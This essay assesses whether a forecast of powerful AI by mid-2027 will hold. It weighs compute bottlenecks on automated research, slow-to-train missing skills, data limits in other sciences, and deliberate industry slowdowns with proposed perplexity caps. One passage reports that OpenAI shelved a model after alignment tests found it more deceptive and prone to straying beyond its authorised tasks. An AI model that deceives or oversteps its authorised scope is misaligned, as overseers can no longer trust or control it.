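A company can copy an AI researcher millions of times, but the copies have to share the same chips for their experiments. If 100,000 chips are available for experiments, 1,000 researchers can use 100 each, while a million AI researchers would have a tenth of a chip each. The first AI able to do all the research may also be slow and expensive. In Eth and Davidson's example, a system needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, so ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

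Small experiments can also give the wrong answer. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the example of "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of a model works on each word. Using invented numbers, he supposes that it makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient, and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. An AI limited to the small run might discard the idea. Past software progress would also look faster than it was, because some of it appeared only as companies built bigger models.

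Davidson thinks this would slow an intelligence explosion only slightly. AI companies probably measure their software progress every few months, and the size of their training runs doesn't change much in that time. But the companies hold the data that would settle the question. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), he and James Tillman discuss why the companies should publish that data.

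Training also takes time. If a full run takes three months, only two consecutive runs can fit before July. Better methods can shorten a run, since doubling training efficiency produces the same model in half the time. But a company has to choose between using that improvement to get the next model sooner and using it to make the model better. It can also keep improving a model it already has, which is quicker but might not add the missing abilities.

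The most pessimistic view of these limits, that extra research labour barely helps unless computing power grows faster too, now looks wrong. Anthropic doubled its pace without increasing its training compute any faster than before. Davidson points out that this doesn't test his own more moderate view, that chips become a limit only later. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

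### The last missing skills

Greenblatt expected the last few skills to take disproportionately long. They are hard to train, and most short tasks don't need them, so AI can look nearly finished while it still lacks them.

Suppose AI research uses 100 skills and AI has 95 of them. If each task draws its skills at random, AI could do without help 90% of short tasks that need two skills, but only 32% of long projects that need 20. Even if AI lacked only one skill, it would need help on a fifth of the long projects. Real skills aren't this separate, and a person can often supply the missing one quickly, but someone has to be there to do it.

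He also noted that AI often takes more than a year to go from beating decent professionals to beating all of them. Automating engineering requires AI to match the best engineers, because only they can do some of the tasks. In mathematics, AI has made this progress faster than he expected. Patel recalls that AI could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024 and won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest such competition, in 2025. In 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

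Outside mathematics, the argument has held up well. OpenAI's agents are still far worse at some parts of research than at others, and the evaluations that AI designs for METR are still borderline at best. Patel now expects automated AI research soon, but he still argues that today's models are less useful in a job because they lack basic learning abilities. A new employee usually learns from a mistake within a few months. If an AI can't learn this way, its developer has to either train each missing skill into it or discover how to make it learn.

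### From engineering to everything else

Greenblatt thought one to four years might pass between the automation of engineering and powerful AI, though he was unsure and had some sympathy for the view that the gap would be small. If the gap is even a year, powerful AI by mid-2027 would have required AI to automate engineering by July 2026, and it didn't. His schedule for Anthropic allowed three and a half months, which would require automating engineering by the middle of March 2027.

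Faster research would shorten the gap, but his estimate already allows for some of that, so halving a year because progress has doubled would count part of the speedup twice. No company has automated its engineering yet, so 2026 provides no direct test of this argument.

Much of the gap comes from other fields. In *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, Reed (2026) disputes the common assumption that AI will soon be superhuman at everything once it takes over AI research. The data that Tadepalli thinks AI may need from those fields could also come slowly. Between now and July, an AI could run about 5,000 one-hour coding experiments one after another, learning from each. If an experiment involves growing cells and measuring the result, and takes three weeks, the AI could run nine in the same period. A laboratory can run many such experiments at once, but they can't build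 on each other's results.

Powerful AI has to be able to do biology as well as the best scientists, but it doesn't have to finish a project by July. It might learn enough from published papers and old data. In Greenblatt's schedule, AI researchers also rapidly reduce the data needed to master a new field in February and March 2027. Davidson also argues that a shortage of data wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion. But if the shortage delayed the explosion by six months, Anthropic's forecast would still be wrong.

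### What if the companies slow down on purpose?

AI companies could also miss the date by choosing to hold back a model. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

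OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers may have waited only a month or so longer. The forecast also counts unreleased models, so shelving one delays powerful AI only if the company stops using it for research or has to repeat some of the training.

The companies have since discussed going further. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, explains that to "pace the frontier" means to slow or pause AI progress deliberately. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the yardstick. This measures how well a model predicts text.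 If p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, then

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

A model that always gives the right word a one in twenty chance has a perplexity of 20, and better models have lower scores.

Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Such training can make an agent much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity might not restrain the agent.

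These are still proposals, and the companies don't agree on what to measure. If they agreed on a limit quickly, it could matter by July, because it would cover systems like powerful AI, which exceeds the best humans in most fields.

Anthropic made no exception in its forecast for delays caused by caution, so if powerful AI hasn't arrived by the cut-off, the forecast is wrong whatever the reason. Anthropic already had its scaling policy in March 2025, so it could have allowed for such delays.

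Other forecasts do have a condition. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If one happens, their forecast should count neither as a success nor as a failure, just as a bookmaker returns the stakes when a match is cancelled. To compare it with Anthropic's, one first has to include the chance of a slowdown. Suppose someone gives powerful AI by July a 15% chance at full speed and a 5% chance with a slowdown, and thinks a slowdown is 20% likely. The overall chance is

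0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 5% = 13%

If AI companies slow down out of caution, extending a forecast's deadline by the amount of progress lost is fairer than cancelling the forecast, because cancelling at the first sign of caution would excuse almost any miss. If the companies stopped work on more capable models for two months in the spring, the deadline for a forecast that assumed full speed would move from 1 July to 1 September. Four months at half speed would also add two months. A late release would add no time if research continued as usual. If the companies stopped indefinitely, nobody could score the forecast properly, and the best remaining evidence would be how much work their strongest models still couldn't do on the day they stopped.
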